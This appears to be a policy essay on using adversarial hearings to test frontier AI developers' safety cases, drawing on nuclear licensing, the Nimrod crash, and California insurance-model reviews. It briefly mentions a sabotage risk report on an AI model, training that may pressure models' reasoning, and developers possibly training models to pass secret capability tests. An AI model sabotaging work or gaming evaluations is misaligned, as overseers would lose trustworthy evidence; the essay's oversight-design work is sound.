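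In the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, coolant drained slowly through a valve that had stuck open, not through the sudden break of a large pipe. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The advisory committee had recommended in one of its written answers that regulators require an analysis of small breaks in all cases. Participants in a hearing on an AI safety case could make a similar mistake if they spent months on one danger that everyone had already thought of.

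Reactors kept running throughout the dispute. The AEC was asked to shut down 20 plants, or reduce their power, on the grounds that the interim criteria were weak. It refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975).

The opponents had to pay their own costs. Lawyers' fees in a complicated agency proceeding could exceed $100,000 at the time, and expert witnesses could easily cost another $40,000 or $50,000, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings*.

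### How often did opponents win?

The cooling hearing was a national proceeding to write a rule. Most nuclear hearings concern a license for a single plant, and opponents did much worse in those. To raise an issue, opponents must submit a contention, which is a specific, supported objection for the licensing board to decide.

The Union of Concerned Scientists submitted 31 safety contentions against the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. The board rejected 17 for reasons such as irrelevance or vagueness, and the group waived three. The board treated ten others as attacks on AEC rules or the cooling criteria, which left one contention. It refused to consider the challenges to the criteria because the national hearing would cover them. The plant got its operating license in September 1972, while the national hearing was still going on.

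The group appealed and lost in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974). It argued, among other things, that the licensing board should have checked the whole safety case itself. The court disagreed, holding that on uncontested points the board only had to decide whether the application contained enough information and whether the staff had reviewed it adequately. The court thought it nearly "ludicrous" to expect the board's two technical members to redo many months of work by the staff and the advisory committee. A three-member board in an AI hearing could not repeat all of a developer's tests either, so it would have to rely on the regulator's staff to check any claim that no intervenor challenged.

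The economist Linda Cohen made the most useful count in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979). She studied 116 reactor units whose owners applied for permits between 1966 and 1974, grouped the objections in each case into broad issues, and recorded how the boards dealt with them. The table shows the results in construction permit decisions for well-organized private groups with lawyers.

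| Outcome | Issues |
|---|---|
| Not a proper issue for a licensing case | 35 |
| Rejected | 33 |
| Considered at length, then rejected | 8 |
| Mixed rulings on procedural points | 13 |
| Monitoring or testing | 7 |
| Settled or decided elsewhere | 4 |
| Minor change granted | 4 |
| Major change granted | 4 |

The four major wins were two procedural rulings and two decisions that forced companies to install cooling towers, which protect rivers and lakes from hot water. None of them made a reactor less likely to melt down. Individuals and state governments that intervened without one of these groups won no major changes.

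Cohen's table probably understates the opponents' influence. In several cases, she found signs that companies had improved their applications before the hearing, especially their plans for checking construction quality. If a company fixes a weakness because it expects questions about it, the board doesn't have to rule on that weakness. As in the utility cases, the threat of a challenge may have prompted some of the improvements.

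*Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1974), by the political scientist Steven Ebbin and the physicist Raphael Kasper, helps explain why opponents lost so often. They interviewed more than 100 people, spent 48 days at hearings, and followed the national cooling hearing and the licensing of two plants, Midland in Michigan and Vermont Yankee. They concluded that the process had failed. Citizens had little money, while companies could pass their costs on to customers. Citizens and lawyers often did not understand the technical issues, and even scientists who intervened lacked data.

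Ebbin and Kasper's *Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy* recommended, among other things, that applicants pay for intervenors, that companies and citizens exchange information more easily, and that the government fund independent centers to assess the effects of new plants. In a review of the book, Duffey, a nuclear engineer who had once been the advisory committee's technical secretary, thought the mass of testimony had led to some changes in plants but had mainly made the proceedings longer. He expected most applicants to deplore paying their opponents.

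Cohen describes one challenge that failed for lack of legal help. In a case against Duke Power, the Carolina Environmental Study Group, which had no lawyer, agreed to a faster type of hearing without realizing that the agreement excluded any evidence that was not already accepted fact. It therefore could not present the journal articles it had collected on the effects of radiation. By one estimate, full participation in a construction case cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the intervenors against Vermont Yankee asked for $25,000 just to take part "minimally" in a side issue.

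### The case that intervenors mostly caused delay

Critics of intervention could accept all of this and still conclude that the hearings were a waste of time, and Cohen's own figures give them some support. After adjusting for the year of application, she found that cases with a well-organized private opponent took about 12 months longer to reach a construction permit. She estimated that each extra month raised a plant's real cost by a little under 1%, so an average intervention would add about 10%.

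The delay depended heavily on what opponents objected to. Objections about accidents and emergency systems, including emergency cooling and earthquakes, were associated with an extra 18 months and a cost increase of about 16%. Objections about quality control, security and evacuation plans were associated with an extra 12 months. Neither objections about normal operation, such as routine releases of radiation, nor arguments over procedure had a measurable effect. Opponents who just filed many motions do not seem to have delayed many plants.

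These figures are not very precise, because only 35 of the 116 units had an operating license by the end of her data and she used the companies' cost estimates for the rest. Difficult plants may also have attracted more opposition. A reactor near an earthquake fault would probably have taken longer to license even if nobody had intervened, and her comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of intervention from the effect of the plant's own problems.

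The longest delays came with the accident issues, even though the licensing boards consistently refused to decide them. Cohen's explanation is that the AEC and the NRC had never settled how much risk of a catastrophe was acceptable, and estimates of that risk differed by many orders of magnitude. Opponents therefore kept raising a question that no board had the authority to answer. The government wanted to shorten licensing by moving disputes out of these cases. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative* describes one proposal to do this by approving sites in advance, so that local objections would not hold up a plant later. Cohen predicted that limiting the scope of review would not reduce delays unless Congress also dealt with acceptable risk.

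Cohen did not think the delays proved that intervenors were useless. The delays came with safety and environmental issues, which she took as a sign that the NRC was examining these issues more deeply than it otherwise would. If the delays had come from procedural maneuvers instead, there would be a case for excluding intervenors. Her data cannot show whether the extra examination was worth 10% of the cost of a reactor.

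An AI regulator should therefore set the acceptable level of risk before its first hearing. Otherwise every intervenor will argue about the threshold in every case, and most frontier models would be superseded before an 18-month delay ended.

### From cross-examination to written questions

Until 2004, hearings on reactor licenses resembled federal trials, with discovery and cross-examination, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS. The NRC had long thought its hearings could be more effective, and had been changing them since 1983, first case by case and then through a 1989 rule that made it harder to get a contention admitted. An opponent must identify a specific dispute with the application, explain the basis for it, and point to supporting facts or expert opinion.

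This keeps out vague complaints, but it also requires an opponent to have an expert, and material for the expert to analyze, before it becomes a party. A group with a well-founded suspicion but no documents may never get far enough to see any. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules of General Applicability* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It allows the NRC to set up procedures that let would-be parties see certain protected information if they need it to qualify for the hearing.

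The 2004 rules went further, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Simplified Hearing Procedures for NRC Adjudications* (2026) still follows this approach. Parties submit written testimony, then written rebuttals. They generally cannot demand documents or answers from each other beyond what the NRC's general rules allow, but NRC staff must give them a file with the application, related correspondence and any available staff reports.

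The parties still get an oral hearing unless they all agree to do without one, but the presiding officer asks the questions. The parties can suggest questions, usually no later than five days before the hearing, and the presiding officer decides whether to use them. During the hearing, they can suggest more only if the presiding officer asks for them. A party that wants to cross-examine a witness must file a motion with a confidential plan that sets out the issue, the goal and the proposed line of questioning. The presiding officer may grant the motion only if cross-examination is "necessary to ensure the development of an adequate record for decision".

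NIRS, Public Citizen and other groups challenged the new rules in court. In *Citizens Awareness Network, Inc.* v. NRC, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, acknowledged that the rules made hearings much less formal and restricted the parties in ways they were not used to. But it upheld the rules after the NRC assured the court that parties could still cross-examine witnesses wherever federal law required it. Opponents could still argue in a particular case that the procedure had denied them a fair hearing. In 2026, the NRC proposed shortening its hearings further.

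The emergency cooling hearing gives some support to both sides of this dispute. Some of its clearest admissions came from 17 written answers rather than from the opponents' more than 50 days of questioning witnesses. The staff complained that the opponents' hostile questioning filled much of the 22,000-page transcript. The opponents once asked for another group of witnesses, then dropped the request when it became clear that the board would insist on relevant questions.

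But someone answering a written question can stop at "no", and a good follow-up question depends on the last answer. METR learned that Anthropic's training might have put pressure on its models' reasoning only because it asked a second time. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, a judge can replace the opponent only by asking equally good questions, and a presiding officer who has spent a few weeks with a safety case will probably miss some follow-ups that the intervenor's expert would have asked. Letting that expert suggest questions during the hearing would be an easy improvement on the NRC's rules.

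### Sizewell B

Britain used a different kind of hearing for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned company that produced electricity for England and Wales, wanted to build the country's first pressurized water reactor for generating electricity there. The government held a public inquiry, led by the lawyer Frank Layfield, from January 1983 to March 1985. According to the economist John Kay, the inquiry sat for 340 days, heard 195 witnesses and received more than 4,000 letters of objection.

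Objectors could cross-examine the company's witnesses, and Layfield also had technical assessors and his own lawyer to ask questions. *The context and conduct of the Sizewell B inquiry*, written while the inquiry was still going on, describes it as turning into something like a commission of investigation. The inquiry therefore combined adversarial and inquisitorial procedure, much like the mixed hearing that Diamond and Zeisel thought might work best.

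The objectors' main difficulty was that the design was unfinished. Britain's nuclear inspectors were still reviewing its safety when the inquiry opened, so objectors had to argue about a safety case that kept changing. A hearing on a new AI model would have the same problem if the developer kept training the model or adjusting its safeguards.

The inquiry exposed a gap similar to the one Cohen found in the United States. British regulators had not explained to the public what level of nuclear risk they considered tolerable, or why. Layfield recommended that they do so, and in 1988 the Health and Safety Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. British regulators later applied the same approach to other dangerous industries. The inquiry's most lasting effect on safety may therefore have come from questioning the standard for tolerable risk rather than the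 reactor itself.

Layfield recommended approving the station, the government consented in 1987, and it opened in 1995. *Sizewell B nuclear inquiry*, a study of the inquiry's first year, judged that the proceedings appeared objective and accurate, but doubted that they were useful for decision-making or gave the public a real part in it. The government had already announced a program of new reactors in 1979, before anyone could question a witness about the first of them. *The Tactics of the Sizewell B Inquiry* (O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue, 1988) cites a well-known paper on "non-decisions", political scientists' term for choices that powerful people keep off the agenda. An AI hearing held after a developer has spent billions of dollars on a model and promised it to customers might also come too late to consider the most important alternatives.

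Kay argues that the inquiry reached the wrong conclusion on economics, and that Sizewell B would not have made economic sense even if later wholesale electricity prices had been twice as high. He admits he has the benefit of hindsight, and oil prices collapsed in 1986, after the hearings had ended. But objectors had disputed the economic case at length, and 340 days of questioning did not lead to the right forecast. The station has not had a serious accident, but that cannot confirm the safety forecast in the way that prices can test an economic one.

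The government did not pay the objectors. A minister told Parliament that the official cost of the inquiry was about £2.5 million (Hansard, 2002). The full cost, including the company's case and the other parties' spending, was several times that, but the government had no figure for it.

### Yucca Mountain

The licensing of Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert, is the closest nuclear example of a well-funded challenge. In June 2008 the US Department of Energy asked the NRC for permission to build an underground repository there for the country's most radioactive waste, and Nevada opposed the project. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, the state and nearby counties received federal grants to study the project and take part in the process, so they could employ experts for years before the application arrived. Congress has barred the NRC itself from paying intervenors.

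They also had much better access to documents than most nuclear opponents. The NRC published the 8,600-page application except for some classified parts. Before the hearing, the parties had to put their relevant documents into a shared electronic library, which eventually held more than three million documents. An intervenor could therefore search for weaknesses before it had to submit its contentions.

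Twelve petitioners filed more than 300 contentions about Yucca Mountain. The NRC's *Atomic Safety & Licensing Board Admits Eight Parties, 299 Contentions* reports that three licensing boards admitted 299 of them, along with eight parties, on May 11, 2009. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *NRC to hear almost all of Nevada's Yucca Mountain concerns* puts the total filed at 318, which means the boards admitted about 94%. California had 22 of its 24 contentions admitted, and Inyo County, in California, had 11 of its 12 admitted (Inyo County, 2009). By comparison, the board at Pilgrim had heard one contention out of 31.

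Money and documents probably explain a lot of this difference, because a contention needs specific facts and expert support. The comparison is rough, though, because Yucca Mountain was the first project of its kind and few settled rules could block a contention. Many of the Pilgrim objections attacked rules or criteria that a licensing board could not change. Some parties were also better placed than others, as the boards turned away representatives of the Timbisha Shoshone Tribe and the Native Community Action Council, at least at first.

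The NRC's staff appealed the admission of several contentions, and the NRC rejected most of the appeal. But it threw out two contentions from Nevada that questioned the Department of Energy's managerial competence and integrity as an institution. A similar ruling would matter a great deal in an AI hearing, because much of a developer's safety case depends on whether the developer designed, ran and reported its own tests carefully and honestly.

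The dispute was also about forecasts that nobody alive could check. The Electricity Forum's *Critics Dominate Final EPA Hearing* reported that a draft federal rule set one limit on radiation for the first 10,000 years and a much weaker one after that. The final rule covered a million years. The Department of Energy had to rely on models of how water would move through the rock and how quickly metal containers would corrode. Opponents could not show that such a forecast was false, but they could show that a particular assumption lacked support, as the opponents of the cooling criteria had done with the 80% figure.

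They never got the chance to do so in front of the judges. In 2010, under a new president who opposed the project, the Department of Energy tried to withdraw its application. A licensing board's *Memorandum and Order* (2010) rejected the withdrawal and admitted further parties. The NRC's commissioners split evenly over that decision, and the hearing stopped in 2011 for lack of money, with the contentions undecided. Nevada got what it wanted through politics. The case shows that funded opponents can turn their doubts into objections that judges consider worth hearing, but it doesn't show how many of the 299 contentions would have survived cross-examination.

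### A safety case that nobody opposed

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel leaked onto a very hot air duct. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was supposed to identify dangers of this kind. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

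BAE Systems wrote most of the safety case, a team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that all three tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years, and that the safety case became paperwork to confirm this. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ did not read BAE's reports before supporting the work, and asked no useful questions at the meeting where the customer accepted it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

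A long safe record is weak evidence about a danger that needs several things to go wrong at once. Part of the danger was also newer than the aircraft, since engineers had added the hot air system and the equipment for refueling in the air over the years. Still, the assumption behind the safety case was not foolish. METR gave similar weight to the fact that the public had used Anthropic's models for weeks or months without a major incident.

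An opponent could have found the largest weakness without discovery or much technical skill, by counting the open hazards in the reports and asking why the work was considered finished. QinetiQ had the access to do this and was independent of BAE, but in the terms of Dewatripont and Tirole's model, it was a neutral investigator with no reward for finding a problem. An intervenor whose reputation depended on finding a serious defeater would at least have had a reason to read the reports.

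One disaster cannot show that opposition improves safety cases. Haddon-Cave examined the Nimrod because it crashed, and many unopposed safety cases have covered systems that never failed. Three Mile Island also happened after opponents had spent years questioning American reactor safety. But the comparison does suggest that an opponent adds the most when people inside the organization already have doubts, because cross-examination can make them state those doubts under oath. The nuclear experts had to do this when they were questioned about emergency cooling, where they already knew that the 80% figure was arbitrary. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case knew that much of it was unfinished, but did not have to say so under oath.

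## How can outsiders test evidence that must stay secret?

Cross-examination does little good if the questioner cannot see the evidence. The usual solution is to show the evidence to a few named people and penalize them if they disclose it. Insurance and nuclear regulators already do this for trade secrets and security details. This approach is harder to use with test results that could help someone build a weapon, and it does little for employees who are afraid to speak.

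### What a developer would withhold

Anthropic blacked out five passages in the public version of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It cited intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR, which had the full text, thought these reasons were mostly fair. It judged that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with fairly little harm.

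Some of the more useful secrets were outside the report. Anthropic privately told METR how the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of the previous model. Partly because of this, METR decided that the older model's good behavior was not strong evidence about the new one. An intervenor who won access only to the five redacted passages would have missed this, so discovery would have to cover more than the safety case itself.

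The table sorts what a developer might withhold and shows where regulators or courts already handle something similar.

| What the developer withholds | Closest existing practice | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Protective orders in insurance and utility cases | Many of the best experts work for competitors |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | California's reviews of catastrophe models, which stay with their owners | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
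| Security details | Restricted access in nuclear hearings | Outside experts need vetting |
| Test results that would help an attacker | Nuclear hearings and British closed hearings | Even a summary may reveal too much |
| Staff opinions | Sworn testimony | Employees may fear for their jobs |

An intervenor would need to run its own tests on the model and sometimes to examine the model's internal workings. It could do both on the developer's computers under supervision, so it would rarely need a copy of the weights.

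### Proposition 103 and the State Farm case

California's Proposition 103, which voters approved in 1988, requires insurers to get the state insurance commissioner's approval before they change their rates. Consumer representatives can intervene, and the insurer pays them if they make a substantial contribution. The law also opens to public inspection all information that insurers give the commissioner under its rate rules. In *State Farm v. Garamendi* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that trade secrets are not exempt. But that case concerned data that insurers reported outside any rate application, and State Farm argues that it can still protect trade secrets in a rate hearing.

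State Farm General, which sells home insurance in California, asked for large rate increases in mid-2024. Consumer Watchdog, a group whose founder wrote Proposition 103, intervened. In January 2025 two huge fires broke out in Los Angeles, and in February the company asked for emergency rates while the case continued. The state's insurance department agreed to a deal within days, but Consumer Watchdog objected and the commissioner ordered a hearing.

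The hearing took place over three days in April. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication, reported much less discussion of how State Farm had estimated its losses than of what might happen if the company failed. Consumer Watchdog's lawyer told the judge that "too big to fail is not a legal argument". The commissioner approved most of what State Farm wanted, on condition that it received $400 million from its parent, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara adopts judge's ruling on State Farm emergency rates* (2025). State Farm would owe refunds with interest if a full hearing later found the rates excessive.

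| Type of policy | Increase first requested | Emergency increase, 2025 | Final increase, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 30% | 17% | 17% |
| Renters | 52% | 15% | 15.65% |
| Condominium owners | 36% | 15% | 5.8% |
| Rental dwellings | 38% | 38% | 32.8% |

The full hearing would have examined the loss estimates more closely. State Farm's written testimony and exhibits for that hearing ran to more than 5,300 pages, but the parties spent months arguing about what else Consumer Watchdog could see and whether the public could ever see it.

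State Farm wanted a protective order that would keep its confidential documents sealed permanently, even if they became evidence. In *CDI's Opposition to State Farm General Insurance Company's Motion for Protective Order* (2025), the California Department of Insurance proposed repeating the arrangement from a State Farm hearing in 2015 and 2016. The company had handed over thousands of documents that it considered confidential, on condition that the other parties kept them secret for the time being. Most turned out to be irrelevant, and the parties eventually destroyed them. State Farm had to justify continued secrecy only for the handful that became evidence. The judge found that State Farm had not shown that these were trade secrets and, for most of them, had not identified what harm disclosure would do. A court upheld the decision to unseal them.

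This order worked well because Consumer Watchdog could read the documents first and later argue about the secrecy of only those that mattered. Under State Farm's proposal, the company would have decided which documents were secret by labeling them, before anyone else had read them.

On October 22, State Farm General (2025) filed a log of documents it was still withholding. They included actuarial reports, summaries of its reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves), guides to setting aside money for claims, and a spreadsheet of model results. The company argued that competitors could copy its methods without paying to develop them. It also refused to hand over some documents because they belonged to its parent, a separate company that had not applied for the rates. An AI regulator would need to prevent a similar gap, since one company could train a model while an affiliate or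 cloud provider held some of the security records.

In August 2025, however, the department asked, with State Farm's support, to take pre-hearing sessions out of public view, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects secrecy bid by State Farm, state agency* (2025). The dispute seems to have been about whether to hold them only online. The judge refused the request and ordered State Farm to name its expert witnesses, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Judge Denies Lara's CDI and State Farm's Attempt to Move Rate Case*.

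In the California Department of Insurance's *Order Adopting Proposed Decision Approving Stipulation, Additional Agreement and Order* (2026), the judge writes that secrecy disputes had consumed much of the most expensive pre-hearing work. State Farm had said it would appeal mid-case if necessary to protect some of the material. The judge paused the case in December 2025 so the parties could negotiate, and they settled in March 2026 without a full hearing. Under the California Department of Insurance's *Stipulation and Request for Proposed Decision and Order re Rate Application* (2026), State Farm and Consumer Watchdog gave up their rights to cross-examine witnesses and subpoena documents.

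State Farm may have had good reasons to protect its methods, but the case shows how a company could use secrecy disputes to make a hearing so slow and expensive that its opponents prefer to settle. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by writing a standard protective order before the first case and requiring the developer to hand over documents while any dispute about publishing them continues.

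Consumer Watchdog's access still had some value, because it let an opponent check the result. The group's actuary examined State Farm's updated applications and finances and concluded that the settled rates were sound. The department's chief actuary reached the same conclusion, though without accepting all of State Farm's methods. But the judge asked only whether anything in the record gave serious reason to doubt the experts, and did not decide which actuarial methods were right.

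The actuary estimated that the settlement saved customers about $492 million compared with State Farm's first requests, while Consumer Watchdog put the reduction at about $530 million. Both figures have the same weakness as Michigan's savings estimates.

### Testing a model that stays with its owner

A catastrophe model is software that simulates many possible disasters and estimates the losses from each. Insurers usually license these models from specialist companies, which keep the details secret. In December 2024 California adopted rules that let insurers use wildfire models to project their total catastrophe losses, and created a separate procedure for reviewing the models. State Farm had filed its applications before this procedure existed.

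The California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure* sets out how to decide what information about a model an insurer must file when it uses the model to justify a rate. The procedure borrows a lot from contested hearings. Participants can demand documents and testimony from the model's owner, present their own experts and cross-examine other parties' experts. An official called the Model Advisor runs the review and can issue subpoenas.

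Participants must first disclose any commercial interest in the model or its competitors and sign a nondisclosure agreement. They cannot share confidential information even with colleagues outside the review, and must return or destroy it afterward. If disclosing a particular secret would irreparably harm its owner, the Model Advisor can withhold it from a participant that does not represent consumers. A similar rule would let an AI regulator hear from a rival developer without showing it all the evidence.

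The first review covered a wildfire model from Verisk, a data company, and lasted from February to July 2025. Verisk and Consumer Watchdog were the parties. The California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025) describes 13 sessions in which Verisk demonstrated the model and went through its components. The Model Advisor also gave Verisk test cases to see how the results changed with different vegetation, buildings and policy terms. It judged that the results fit Verisk's account of how the model works.

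An AI regulator could do something similar with unreleased models. Intervenors would choose the test questions, the developer would run them, and everyone bound by the protective order would see the results. An independent observer should watch the run, because otherwise the intervenors would have to trust that the developer had used the right model version and safeguards.

The required information about a wildfire model becomes public once an insurer relies on the model in a rate application. The California Department of Insurance's *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025) therefore describes the model's owner as controlling disclosure, since the owner can refuse to let insurers use the model this way. Mercury Insurance was the first company to file with the Verisk model, according to Insurance Journal's *Mercury Seeks 6.9% Rate Increase Based on New Cat Modeling Regulation* (2025).

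Part of this bargain would suit AI. A developer should be free to keep a test secret from everyone, but should not then be able to use it to support its safety case. If the regulator already knows about the test, it can draw conclusions from the developer's silence. Eventual publication, the other half of the bargain, would be dangerous for results that could help someone make a weapon.

A review lasts four years unless the owner makes a substantive change to the model. After such a change, a new review can focus on whether the old requirements need updating. AI developers change their models so often that few reviews would last four years, but limiting the next review to the changes would avoid a lot of repetition.

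### What critics say about the model reviews

Before the rules took effect, Consumer Watchdog (2024) objected that they set no uniform standards and did not require anyone to prove a model reliable before insurers used it. It also complained that the procedure was voluntary and set no minimum for what would become public. The Consumer Federation of America called the draft procedure's output "extremely vague" in its *Comments of CFA During Workshop Regarding Catastrophe Modeling and Ratemaking* (2024).

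Consumer Watchdog's *Broken Promise*, published after the first reviews, calls the reviews secretive. The group complained that modeling companies did not have to give regulators or the public access to their models, so nobody could test whether the resulting rate increases were valid. The department's test cases partly address this complaint, because an outsider can learn a lot about a model by choosing its inputs. But an outsider would learn more by using the model freely and following up on surprising results than from 13 demonstrations by the owner.

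In *The First PRID*, the fire engineer Nathan Wittasek considers confidential review followed by disclosure a "defensible administrative bargain", but also a constrained form of public participation.

Outside scrutiny also depends on who chooses to take part. The California Department of Insurance addressed its notice about a second model, from Karen Clark & Company, to the company alone. For a later review of a Cotality model, it admitted an insurance business and a local fire-safety group, according to its *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure*. An AI regulator that relied on volunteers might find several opponents for a famous model and none for a less famous but equally dangerous one.

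The payment rules may discourage people from taking part. A participant can request its fees only after an insurer has used the model in a rate application and that case has ended. If no insurer ever uses the model, the participant receives no fees. A small group of AI experts could hardly afford to work on these terms.

California's regulator and its most active intervenor are also fighting over fees more generally. In October 2024 the chief judge of the California Department of Insurance awarded Consumer Watchdog compensation in six cases. The department's lawyers challenged the awards, and the department reopened them in its *Order Granting Request for Reconsideration of Decisions Awarding Compensation*. New rules that took effect in August 2026 may require intervenors to disclose their funding sources and possible conflicts of interest. The department argues in *Commissioner Lara's landmark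 transparency and accountability reforms now in effect* (2026) that policyholders can end up paying the fees, which came to more than $14.4 million between 2013 and 2026. It also cites a Farmers Insurance request that department staff cut from 6.9% to about 1.5% without any intervenor costs.

The department can reasonably ask who funds an intervenor before showing it trade secrets, because a competitor could pay a friendly group to get them. But the department also decides whether to pay people who have opposed its positions, and it could use questions about funding to make their work harder. An AI regulator could let an official outside the agency decide which intervenors see trade secrets and which get paid.

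### Florida's expert commission

Florida reviews hurricane models outside any contested case. In 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew, the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. Its members include actuaries, academic experts and the state's insurance consumer advocate. The commission publishes standards, and a team of specialists visits each modeling company to inspect the model, including material the company will not release. The commission then votes on whether the model meets the standards. It can close to the public the parts of its meetings that deal with trade secrets.

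This meets one of Consumer Watchdog's main objections to the California procedure, because every model faces the same published standards and either passes or fails. Insurers can then use an accepted model without defending its science again in every rate case. The disadvantage is that the reviewers are neutral and nobody has the job of proving a model wrong. If the specialists miss a problem in the confidential material, outsiders probably won't be able to find it.

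Florida also seems more protective of insurers' data. *State Farm's Dirty Little Secret Part 2* (DeField, 2016) describes a state court's ruling that certain reports State Farm's Florida company had to send to its regulator were trade secrets.

A public model is another way to check a secret one. Florida paid for one at a state university, and California decided in October 2025 to develop its own for wildfires, according to The Auto Channel's *California to Create First Public Wildfire Catastrophe Model to Empower Homeowners* (2025). The Consumer Federation of America wanted the regulator to compare private models with the public one and investigate large differences. An AI regulator could similarly keep its own dangerous-capability tests and ask the developer to explain any large difference in results. These tests would also have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to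 pass them.

### Evidence that nobody should publish

A presiding officer usually has several ways to protect evidence. The NRC's rules for civil fraud cases, in the Code of Federal Regulations, let a judge limit the subjects of discovery, exclude everyone except designated people, seal the results, or order that a trade secret "be disclosed only in a designated way". The same measures could protect an AI developer's training methods.

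Nuclear licensing also involves information that could help an attacker, such as how guards protect a reactor. The NRC calls this safeguards information. To see it, people generally need to pass a background check and show that they need it for their work. The Code of Federal Regulations allows would-be intervenors to apply for access before they have to submit specific objections, and an AI regulator could do the same.

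Suppose a developer asks its model 400 questions about making a biological weapon and reports that six answers were useful. An intervenor would want to know whether those six covered trivial steps or the hardest ones. The regulator could let a vetted biologist who works for the intervenor read the answers in a secure room, question the developer's expert in a closed session, and publish a conclusion without the details. The public would still have to trust the biologist, but the biologist would not be working for the developer.

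### Special advocates

Some evidence may be too sensitive even for the intervenor's own experts. Britain has dealt with a similar problem since 1997 by using special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent someone in hearings that the person cannot attend. The government first used them in immigration appeals involving national security, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended closed hearings to other civil cases. A special advocate sees the secret evidence, argues for disclosing more of it, and cross-examines the government's witnesses.

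The main criticism is that an advocate who has seen the secret evidence generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent unless the court allows it. Suppose the evidence places a suspect at a meeting on a particular day. The suspect may have been in hospital, but the advocate cannot ask. Asking the court for permission can also reveal the defense's thinking to the government, which may object to the question. Special advocates have called the procedure unfair and complained of too little access to independent experts.

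In 2009 the House of Lords provided a partial remedy in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*, a case about control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts. The judges ruled that suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

The criticism is less serious for AI hearings, because an intervenor is not defending its own past conduct and so will rarely have an alibi that only it knows about. It can also give the advocate a list of technical questions in advance. But a lawyer who cannot consult the intervenor's scientists may not understand the answers. An AI regulator that used special advocates should therefore give each one a vetted technical expert and require the developer to provide a public summary of, for example, how many tests failed and how seriously.

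### The OpenAI dismissals

Some important evidence exists only in employees' memories. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

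The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have a good safety reason for talking to an evaluator and still share something they should not, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against critics. Outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy, the investigators' findings, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

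A presiding officer could order both sides to produce this material and question the researchers and their managers under oath. The hearing would need to find out whether the researchers knew of a problem that the safety case left out, and whether their colleagues still felt able to report one. It would not have to decide whether the firings were lawful. The presiding officer would have to treat such questions as relevant, whereas the NRC threw out Nevada's challenges to the Energy Department's integrity.

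A subpoena would also require an employee to answer, whereas one who volunteers information to an outsider chooses to take a risk. Under a protective order, the employee could answer fully without deciding alone which secrets an outsider may hear. OpenAI's interest in controlling sensitive information would then justify closing the room for that part of the testimony, but not preventing it.

Oaths do not prevent retaliation, however. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. Outside evaluators such as METR are not among these recipients, so the law would not clearly protect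 an employee who spoke to them. It also leaves out most ordinary doubts, such as a belief that a survey was badly designed, even though these could matter a great deal in a hearing.

American nuclear law protects employees who testify in proceedings under the nuclear safety laws. A law on AI hearings could protect witnesses in the same way, along with employees who speak to approved evaluators or to intervenors bound by a protective order. It should cover honest doubts as well as suspected violations. Even so, a witness who keeps their job may lose promotions or friends, so some employees will probably stay silent under any law.

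### Discovery in lawsuits against OpenAI

Ordinary lawsuits can also force a developer to disclose evidence. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

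If the cases reach discovery, the states could ask for internal tests of how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users, warnings from staff, and records of why the company released or delayed a safeguard. They could also question executives under oath and compare what the company knew with what it told the public. METR can demand far less than this, and some of the evidence would also help in judging a safety case. A company that had ignored its own tests of harm to children would deserve less trust when it described its tests for weapons.

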